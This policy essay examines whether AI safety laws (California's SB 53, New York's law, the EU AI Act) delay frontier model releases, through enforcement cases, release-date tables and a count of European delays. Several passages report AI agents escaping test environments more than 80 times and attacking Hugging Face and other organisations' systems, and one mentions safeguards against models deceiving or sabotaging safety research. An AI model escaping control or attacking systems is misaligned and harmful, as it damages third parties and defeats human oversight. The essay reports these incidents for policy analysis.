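Audits could become the clearest case of repeated work. If other states also require them and accept the same auditor's report, the second audit will take very little extra work. If each state sets its own standard, a company may have to explain the same decisions to several auditors every year. The chatbot breakdown of New York's original bill put the first audit at 300 to 400 hours and each later one at 200 to 280. These figures are guesses, but they make the audit one of the larger items in the breakdown.

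A yearly audit is not tied to a launch date, so it could affect releases only indirectly. For instance, an auditor might find that a company had approved a model before reading all its test results, and the company might then lengthen its approval process. Evidence on this should start to come from Illinois in 2028, unless Congress overrides the state's law first.

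## Does a legally binding safety framework hold models back?

If a developer has promised not to release a dangerous model without a particular safeguard, SB 53 could delay the model far more by making that promise binding than through the paperwork it requires. A report takes days to finish, but a missing safeguard can take weeks or months to build. The law could also have the opposite effect, because it gives developers a reason to make fewer promises.

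### How a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to deploy a model above a certain threshold of danger without certain safeguards. In 2024, a company that broke this promise could expect bad press and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public. SB 53 made breaking it illegal for large frontier developers, because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists a company's failure to follow its own framework as a ground for a penalty, separate from a missing document or a forbidden statement.

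The transparency report makes a breach harder to hide, because it must describe the steps the developer took to follow its framework, and the law forbids misleading statements about compliance. A company that released the model in the example would have to admit that the safeguards were missing or commit a second violation by claiming otherwise.

The law's good-faith exemption covers only the ban on false statements, and the same section has no such exemption for a company's duty to comply with its own framework. A company that honestly misread its framework could therefore have a defence for wrongly saying it complied but still be liable for not complying.

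The state also has ways to detect violations. If a company redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that employees who assess or manage critical safety incidents may report violations of SB 53 to the attorney general, and may sue a company that retaliates. Those employees are among the people most likely to know that a safeguard isn't ready.

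The wording determines how firm the duty is. The statute requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. A promise to consider extra safeguards above a threshold describes an approach, and it would be very hard to show that the company hadn't considered them. The duty also covers only frontier models, so the attorney general might first have to prove that a model crossed the computing threshold.

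A company can change its framework without anyone's approval, and nothing in the section forbids it from weakening a promise. It only has to publish any material change, and its reasons for the change, within 30 days. The framework must also explain what would lead the company to update it. If a framework says that only the company's board can loosen a threshold, loosening it without a board vote would presumably be a breach.

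### Waiting, breaking the promise or rewriting it

Suppose a company has finished a model, but a safeguard promised in its safety framework needs three more weeks. The company can delay the release, break the law by releasing the model anyway, or release it lawfully by rewriting the framework and publishing its reasons.

SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to break its safety framework but still lets the company rewrite it. A well-advised company would therefore rarely break its framework. It would wait three weeks if it expected the delay to do less harm than criticism from customers, journalists and its own staff for publicly weakening the framework. Otherwise, it would rewrite the framework. The size of the fine thus matters less than it first appears. A much larger fine would give companies a stronger reason not to break their frameworks, but they could rewrite them instead, without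 delaying any model.

A law that makes a company's safety framework binding delays a model only if the company would otherwise have ignored the framework and now chooses to wait rather than rewrite it. If the company would have followed the framework anyway, its own policy causes the delay, as it would have in 2024, before the law applied.

The opposite prediction is that companies will promise less in their frameworks. Lawyers might change "will not" to "may not", remove numerical thresholds, or cut promises that the statute doesn't require. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the penalties steep and advises developers to work closely with counsel. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* went further, suggesting that a company's safest course is probably to say nothing about catastrophic risk at all. The law could even speed up a release if it led a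 company to drop a promise that it would otherwise have kept.

If a company held a model back and gave its legal duty as a reason, that would be evidence of delay. Weaker wording in the documents that SB 53 covers would be evidence that companies promise less, especially if the same companies kept stronger promises in documents that it doesn't cover. The Future of Life Institute found longer frameworks in 2026, but length doesn't settle the matter because a long document can contain few firm commitments.

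### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by how dangerous their abilities are. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, and therefore the law. The accusation was public, but the article doesn't mention a formal complaint to the state.

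According to Nolan, the framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model.

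OpenAI then had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

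The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI explained what the rule meant in the same document that announced a release under it, which is close to amending the rule. But SB 53 would have allowed an amendment too. OpenAI could have openly limited the safeguards to autonomous models, published its reasons within 30 days, and released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same date. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which may choose and change their own plans as long as they don't violate them or lie about them.

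The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over the model appears to have followed by December 2026.

There is no sign of delay on either side's account. If the Midas Project is right, the new duty failed to hold back a model whose safeguards weren't ready, and if OpenAI is right, the framework never required it to wait. OpenAI may have tested the model more carefully because its framework had become binding, but nobody in the dispute claimed this. The case does suggest that a company can avoid waiting without weakening a promise in advance, if the wording is loose enough for the company to interpret once the model is ready.

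### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, which went well beyond anything SB 53 requires. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning follows the prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. The revised policy centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, so it relies more on Anthropic explaining what it is doing and less on a fixed rule about when to stop.

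The timing fits the second prediction, since Anthropic weakened a major promise within two months of promises becoming enforceable. But nothing else connects the two events. Anthropic cited competition as its concern, and nobody involved appears to have named SB 53 as a reason.

Anthropic's documents also suggest that SB 53 was not the reason it dropped the pledge. By then the company had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. If it had mainly feared enforcement, it could have left the pledge out of that framework and kept it in its voluntary policy, which the duty to comply presumably didn't cover. Instead it removed the pledge from the voluntary policy. Leaving it there would not have eliminated the legal risk, because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, but a company can avoid misleading anyone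 about a pledge by honoring it.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model, although its policy no longer contained the company's earlier promise to pause. Evidently, other pressures can slow a developer even without a binding commitment.

### Astra at OpenAI's highest risk level

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra looks more like a delay that a binding framework might cause. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach "Critical", the level above "High", for cybersecurity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

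On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began giving a limited set of organizations access, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

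OpenAI therefore held back an ability for much longer than it held back the model. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is itself a safeguard, so a company can easily set a strict threshold, promise strong protection at the Critical level, and still sell the rest of the model as soon as the filter works. A framework that required the company to withhold the whole model would be more likely to cause a long delay.

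The 27 days between OpenAI's warning and the first access don't measure the delay, because nobody outside the company knows when it would have released Astra without the Critical finding, and some of the preparation would have happened anyway. OpenAI also had strong reasons for caution apart from the California statute, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It paused some training that summer and later shelved the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

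It isn't clear that California could have enforced the Critical threshold under SB 53. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy. If the newer document contains the same commitment for Critical models, the safeguards were also a legal duty. If it doesn't, OpenAI was following a rule that the state perhaps could not have enforced under the law's duty to comply. No public account of Astra's release appears to name SB 53 as the reason for staged access.

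The two OpenAI documents fit the prediction that companies will keep their more ambitious promises out of legally binding frameworks. But companies also need to satisfy the EU Code and New York's law, and OpenAI may have written a new framework because it was convenient to have one document for all of them. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing the two texts in detail to see which commitments OpenAI left in the voluntary one.

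### Enforcement so far

As of December 2026, California appears not to have brought a public case under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta was still setting up part of his enforcement capacity when the law took effect. In February he said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Stanford Law School's critique had warned of a bottleneck because SB 53 relies on an office that also handles consumer protection, antitrust, environmental and civil rights cases.

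The Hugging Face attack led to the first major investigation of a frontier developer's testing. California Attorney General Bonta announced it in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), mentions monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws" but does not name SB 53.

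On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, then "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

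California accuses OpenAI of doing less than it told the public it was doing, which closely resembles a breach of SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. A violation of SB 53 might in principle help prove an unlawful practice, but neither of the suit's two main claims is brought under SB 53.

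Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, who objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The allegations may fail in court.

The choice of law affects what the state can win. International Business Times UK reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court might count the violations differently. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices. An order restricting how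 OpenAI tests its models could slow its research far more than a capped fine.

If that suit succeeds, it will also suggest that California didn't need SB 53 to hold a company to some of its public safety promises. SB 53 would then have a smaller effect than a simple comparison of voluntary and binding promises implies. The law would still matter when a company broke its framework without misleading anyone or causing harm.

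Private groups cannot sue under SB 53 when a company breaks its framework, but they have used the same older law. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want a court to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models.

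The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite. These statements come from an interview and a securities filing, but lawyers could use a candid SB 53 report in the same way. That gives companies a reason to disclose less even if California never fines anyone under SB 53.

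The record by the end of 2026 gives a company whose safeguard is three weeks late little reason to fear SB 53 itself. In February, OpenAI was accused of releasing a model in breach of its framework, with no visible penalty. California sued the company only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A developer could reasonably conclude that causing an accident is a greater legal risk than breaching its framework. That gives it a reason to finish the safeguards it thinks will prevent accidents, whether or not its framework mentions them.

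There are no public cases, so no court has decided whether a developer's own interpretation of an ambiguous framework should prevail. The lack of cases doesn't prove that nobody is investigating, or that companies are breaking the law. More precise frameworks would leave less room for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. From January 2027, New York's attorney general can also sue large frontier developers that depart from their frameworks, so companies will no longer be able to judge their legal risk by California's restraint alone.

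## Have models reached Europe later because of the AI Act?

AI companies have released some models in the European Union months later than in the United States. Many of the best-known delays date from before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, though critics of European regulation often blame the Act. The largest published count of these delays attributes most of them to regulation, mainly to a much older data protection law.

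### A count of 375 releases

The count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Its researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. GovAI's technical reports get extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

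Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. These percentages combine late releases with models that never arrived, so they cannot be used to calculate an average delay.

The report's 68 cases of delay or non-release appear to combine EU and UK cases, so a model that was late in both markets counts twice. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 for the EU, and 7% is about 26 for the UK, which together make roughly 68 after allowing for rounding. If every model that came late to the UK also came late to the EU, the 68 cases involve only about 41 models.

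GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for European languages or a product that wasn't ready. The report's summary doesn't give a main cause for the remaining three. Since the 56 cases seem to cover both markets, we can't tell from them how many models regulation delayed in the EU alone.

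Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK. The combined rate for the other three must therefore be below the average. For example, if Meta made a quarter of all the releases, the others' combined rate in the EU would be about 6%.

The researchers also checked how long Europeans had to wait for the best model at the time, as ranked by Epoch AI's capability index. Britain never had to wait. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked first but people in the EU couldn't use it on Anthropic's website. European developers could still build Opus into their own software from the first day, because Anthropic opened its programming interface (API) to them and to Americans at the same time.

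The wait for Opus was part of a longer wait for Claude itself. According to Markeviciute's *Consumer waiting game*, Anthropic launched its Claude assistant in the United States and Britain on 11 July 2023, with the Claude 2 model, and opened it across Europe 308 days later, on 14 May 2024. Opus's 71-day delay runs from its release on 4 March to that same date, so it apparently ended when Anthropic opened the whole website to Europeans. A single decision like this can produce several late releases in a dataset, so the 68 cases are weaker evidence than 68 separate decisions would be.

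### How data protection law delays a model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. The text and images that companies use to train models contain many people's names, opinions and photographs, and the regulation was written before companies trained chatbots on such data. A company may have to persuade a regulator that its training was lawful, or wait for guidance, before it launches in Europe.

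GovAI found that data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text-only models. That fits this finding, because a face or voice can identify a person.

Data protection law may also explain some of Meta's high rate, since Meta owns social networks full of personal posts. Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, reports that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States. She also reports that X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its Grok model after the Irish data protection authority took it to court. In that case the law changed how a company could train its model, and may also have affected the model's release timing.

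Delays generally became rarer over the eight years. GovAI suggests two explanations. The companies grew from research groups into businesses with proper compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If the second is right, a law may cause most of its delays while companies are still working out what the regulator wants. The AI Act would then be most likely to delay models in its first years of enforcement, which have only just begun.

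The best-known European delays involve consumer products. The dates below come from Markeviciute.

| Product | American launch | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude assistant | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | About 10 months |
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | 14 May 2024 | Late March 2025 | About 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | March to April 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
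| Sora (OpenAI's video generator) | December 2024 | Late February 2025 | 2 to 3 months |

All four products reached the EU before the AI Act's model duties applied. Jackson reports that Apple was worried about a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on the largest online platforms.

The companies knew in 2024 that the AI Act was coming, so it could have influenced them in advance. But a company that feared the new duties had a reason to release its model in Europe early, because models released there before August 2025 would get two extra years to comply.

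Markeviciute writes that major American technology launches typically reach the EU three to five months late. That estimate seems too high for language models, since GovAI found that most had no delay. Her examples are products that came late, including phone features and driverless taxis, whereas GovAI also counted on-time releases.

### What the comparison with Britain can show

Britain kept a data protection law similar to the EU's after Brexit, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe its approach to AI as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one. If the AI Act were delaying models, they should reach Britain sooner than the EU, and the gap should have grown after August 2025.

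The difference over the whole period was four percentage points, or about 15 releases. This can't measure the AI Act's effect, because the EU was already behind Britain before the Act's duties applied. The Claude assistant reached Britain ten months before the rest of Europe, under similar data protection laws and when neither market had an AI Act in force. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. Language may also matter, since a company can launch in Britain with an English product.

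The change over time is more informative. GovAI found no public release from the first five months of 2026 that a company had delayed or withheld in either market. The gap between the two markets had therefore disappeared while the AI Act's duties applied in only one of them.

Britain is a poor comparison when a company plans a single European launch. In January 2025, an article in Fortune (2025) blamed regulation for Sora still being unavailable in both the EU and Britain. The AI Act could not have applied to Sora's British launch. However, a company could in future hold back a model in Britain until it finishes its EU paperwork, because it wants one launch date for the whole region. The Act would then have delayed the model in both places, and comparing them would not reveal the delay.

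### Ten months of evidence about the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay or non-release. This is the most direct finding so far on whether the Act slows European releases, but it covers only the ten months from August 2025 to May 2026, when the Commission could not fine anyone. A company could have released a model with incomplete documents and planned to finish them before August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

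The absence of delays in early 2026 could partly be luck. The dataset averages about four releases a month, or about 20 in five months. If each release had an independent 11% chance of delay, which is the long-run EU rate, the chance of seeing no delays among 20 would be about one in ten. The companies may well have released more than 20 models in that time, which would make luck a less likely explanation. Delays were also already falling, so some of the improvement probably had nothing to do with the AI Act.

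The causes of late launches are less certain than the dates. GovAI had to rely on public sources, and much of the public information about a late launch comes from the company responsible. Meta has campaigned against European AI rules, so it benefits if people think those rules deprive them of products. Any company would also rather blame a regulator than admit that it had too few servers. Both motives could have inflated GovAI's count of 56 cases attributed to regulation.

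The same bias makes the finding on the AI Act somewhat more believable. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* lists the Act among the laws that technology companies most often cite when a product comes late to Europe. If companies were eager to blame the Act and GovAI still found no strong evidence that it delayed releases, its effect on model releases up to May 2026 was probably small. But a company has little reason to announce a delay of a week or two, and public sources would not include a reason it never gave.

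GovAI's early 2026 figures show no late public releases by any of the four companies, although Meta had predicted that the EU Code of Practice would throttle the deployment of frontier models in Europe. Meta was the only one of the four that refused to sign the Code. If the Code's extra measures slowed the signatories, the delay did not appear as a gap between American and European launches.

### Uncertainty and the consumer groups' reply

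In May 2026 the heads of ASML, Airbus, Mistral AI and several other European firms made a broader complaint about the AI Act, warning that Europe risked regulating itself out of the global AI race, according to The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions*. EU lawmakers agreed that month to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in employment and education. Officials said companies still lacked the guidance and technical tools they needed to comply.

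Those officials conceded that a law can burden a company before anyone knows exactly what it requires. The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that those duties were delaying releases. But developers of those models could face the same uncertainty about what the AI Office will accept.

Matt Brittin, then Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that the EU had introduced more than 100 pieces of legislation affecting the digital economy since 2019, and that their complexity was the real challenge. On this view, the AI Act could contribute to a delay without being its main cause. For example, a lawyer who needs a month to clear a product under the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act may need six weeks once the AI Act applies too. GovAI names a primary cause for each case, so its method could miss the two weeks added by the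 AI Act.

Consumer groups accept that companies have delayed products but deny that the delays hurt Europeans much. Jackson reports that Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews that products are "simply not safe" to release in Europe yet if their makers can't guarantee that they comply with the law. He thinks companies should make their products comply before launch, rather than have the law changed to suit new products. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer with the privacy group noyb, added that people don't expect companies to train AI on their public posts.

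Pant's argument works best when the company uses the delay to fix something. Europeans benefit from a three-month wait if the product arrives with better privacy controls, but not if it arrives unchanged because lawyers eventually decided that it had been legal all along. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the American and European versions of each late product, since launch dates alone don't show what changed.

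John Lidiard, a co-author of the GovAI report, takes a middle position. He told Markeviciute that policymakers should treat delayed access to models as one factor when they design AI rules. The European Parliament was then considering changes to make data rules, the largest known cause of European delays, more workable for AI. If it adopts them, the total number of delays could fall just as enforcement of the AI Act is beginning, even if the Act causes some new ones.

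### Europe's wait for Mythos

GovAI's finding for early 2026 applies only to public releases. In the same months, companies offered some of their most powerful models only to selected organisations, including three that GovAI lists: Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. A European hospital or power company could therefore have had every public model on time and still lacked the one best able to find flaws in its software.

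Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited it to vetted institutions so that they could find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploited them. Most of the first partners were American. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the British AI Security Institute also got to test the model, but no EU authority did.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament asked for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to be able to test such models. Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos, if it needed it, once the AI Office could enforce the Act in August.

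Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, and months of negotiation followed. The European side had to set up a secure way to use the model, Agence Europe reported. The talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU computer systems while European bodies used Mythos. American restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models then complicated the negotiations.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that neither ENISA nor the British institute got the newer Mythos 5.1. By contrast, ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*.

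The AI Act probably did not cause the wait for Mythos. Anthropic had restricted the model in the United States too, and the reported obstacles were the terms of secure access and American policy. ENISA also got the other company's model, Astra, quickly under the same Act. The Commission's new powers may even have helped conclude the Mythos talks. Punto Informatico describes ENISA's access as one of the first practical uses of the Act's power to examine models directly, although the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

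Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that a staged release to vetted users is the kind of safeguard that European guidance on systemic risk recommends. A company could therefore restrict a future model partly to comply with the Act. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare, and it would have had those reasons without any European law.

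### The Commission's first requests

The Commission began to use its new powers within a month of receiving them. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Some accounts date them to 29 August, the weekend on which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, publicised them on LinkedIn.)

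In one set of requests, about safety, the AI Office asked companies about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests followed the July incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that the AI Office also asked about safeguards against unsanctioned actions and plans for responding when a model escapes its test environment.

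The other set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law. In October, Virkkunen said the safety questions had gone to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms.

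In August, the AI Accountability Lab counted 20 models without a training summary, which the Act requires. The Commission's first public response to such gaps was to send companies the copyright requests. A request for information doesn't take a model off the market, but a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

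Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies as of 11 October and that the requests were not findings of wrongdoing. No fine or order to withdraw a model appears to have become public by early December.

The safety requests are more likely to affect future releases. Virkkunen said in October that models had become so advanced that evaluating them required great expertise and enough time. The Commission had therefore sent companies guidance on carrying out outside evaluations. She also thought fierce competition might lead companies to release products without enough testing.

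Suppose a developer currently gives outside evaluators one week with a finished model, and extends this to three weeks because of the Commission's guidance. If everything else is ready, the launch moves back by two weeks. The AI Act would have caused that delay, and Virkkunen would presumably think the law was working properly.

Her remarks could also make companies more guarded. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she suggested that companies' warnings about their own models might be marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. This is a politician's opinion and has no legal force, but a developer writing a frank Model Report for the AI Office might still wonder whether the Commission would use the report to justify restricting the model. The developer could then delay the European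 launch or describe the danger in milder words.

### Releases since enforcement began

Whether enforcement has delayed public releases in the EU is still an open question. Nobody appears to have published a count like GovAI's for models released since 2 August 2026. ENISA's early access to Astra doesn't answer it, because an agency can receive a model before or after European customers do.

Documents required by the Act could help show whether it has delayed models in Europe. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Anthropic's and Mistral's separate training summaries can show different dates of market placement for related models. Researchers could compare those dates with the American launch dates and check whether any gap also appears in Britain.

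Comparing European and American release dates would not reveal a delay that a company applied in every market. If a developer gave its evaluators two more weeks to satisfy the AI Office, it would probably hold back the American launch too, because the evaluators might find a problem that it would want to fix for all customers.

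## Have American releases slowed since California's law took effect?

We have to compare American releases with earlier American ones to detect a delay that a developer applied in every market. If writing transparency reports delayed models for long, record-setting models should have become rarer after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. They didn't, but a delay of days or even a few weeks could easily go unnoticed in the release dates.

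### Record-setting models in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and marks each model that beat the previous best score when it came out. GPT-5 scores 150, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Record-setting model | Release date | Score | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|
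| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 104 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 16 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 |
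| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | Not in this edition | 84 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | About 167 | 2 |

The scores come from the early September 2026 edition, except Astra's, which Epoch published later. Between 1 January and 3 September, developers set records on four dates in 2025 and six in 2026. Over the same months, the best score rose by 7.3 points in 2025 and by about 12 in 2026.

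These figures make 2026 look better because the period ends on the day OpenAI released Astra. If both periods end on 31 August instead, each year has four record dates, and the rise is 7.3 points in 2025 and 7.4 in 2026. Progress in 2026 therefore looks much faster than in 2025 or about the same, depending on the end date, but it doesn't look slower with either date.

The count also changes between editions, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in. An earlier edition put Fable 5 at 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro, so Fable 5 set no record and 2026 had only three record dates by the end of August. Counting models instead of dates also changes the total, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each beat the old record on the same day as their Pro versions. By that method, 2025 had five record-setting models up to 3 September and 2026 had eight. Dates are the better unit here, since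 a company that launches two versions together has made one decision about when to launch.

In 2025, developers set records on seven dates and the best score rose by 12.4 points. The 2026 figures were almost as high by 3 September, and later releases may have pushed them above 2025's. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that it matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. He gives no score, so it isn't clear whether either model beat GPT-6 Astra.

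Releases also don't appear to have slowed when models that set no record are counted. Epoch's table includes 26 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released between January and July 2025, and 29 from the same months of 2026. This count is rougher, because it depends on which models Epoch chose to test and counts a small, cheap model the same as a flagship.

### Why a steady pace doesn't clear the law

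This comparison can isolate the law's effect only if 2026 would have looked like 2025 without it. A better test would compare the developers SB 53 covers with similar ones it doesn't, to see whether the uncovered group sped up while the covered group didn't. No such uncovered group exists in the United States, since the law covers all the main developers.

Chinese developers are the nearest substitute for a control group. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of California's threshold, so SB 53 probably doesn't apply to it. In Epoch's September table, the best Chinese model was 8.6 points below the American record at the end of 2025 and about 5 points below it at the end of July 2026.

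The American lead shrank, as opponents of the law had predicted, but it shrank because Chinese models improved faster. The American record was still rising as fast as it had a year earlier. The lead later widened again, and Astra's score in September was nearly ten points above that of Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in July. The size of the lead is weak evidence of a reporting law's effect, because Chinese and American developers also differ in their chip supply and in how much they can learn from models already on the market.

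A more serious problem is that AI models now do much of the work of building their successors, which should have made releases faster in 2026 than in 2025. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal models had roughly doubled the company's rate of progress, though with many uncertainties. The newsletter article *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* cites Anthropic's own figure that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

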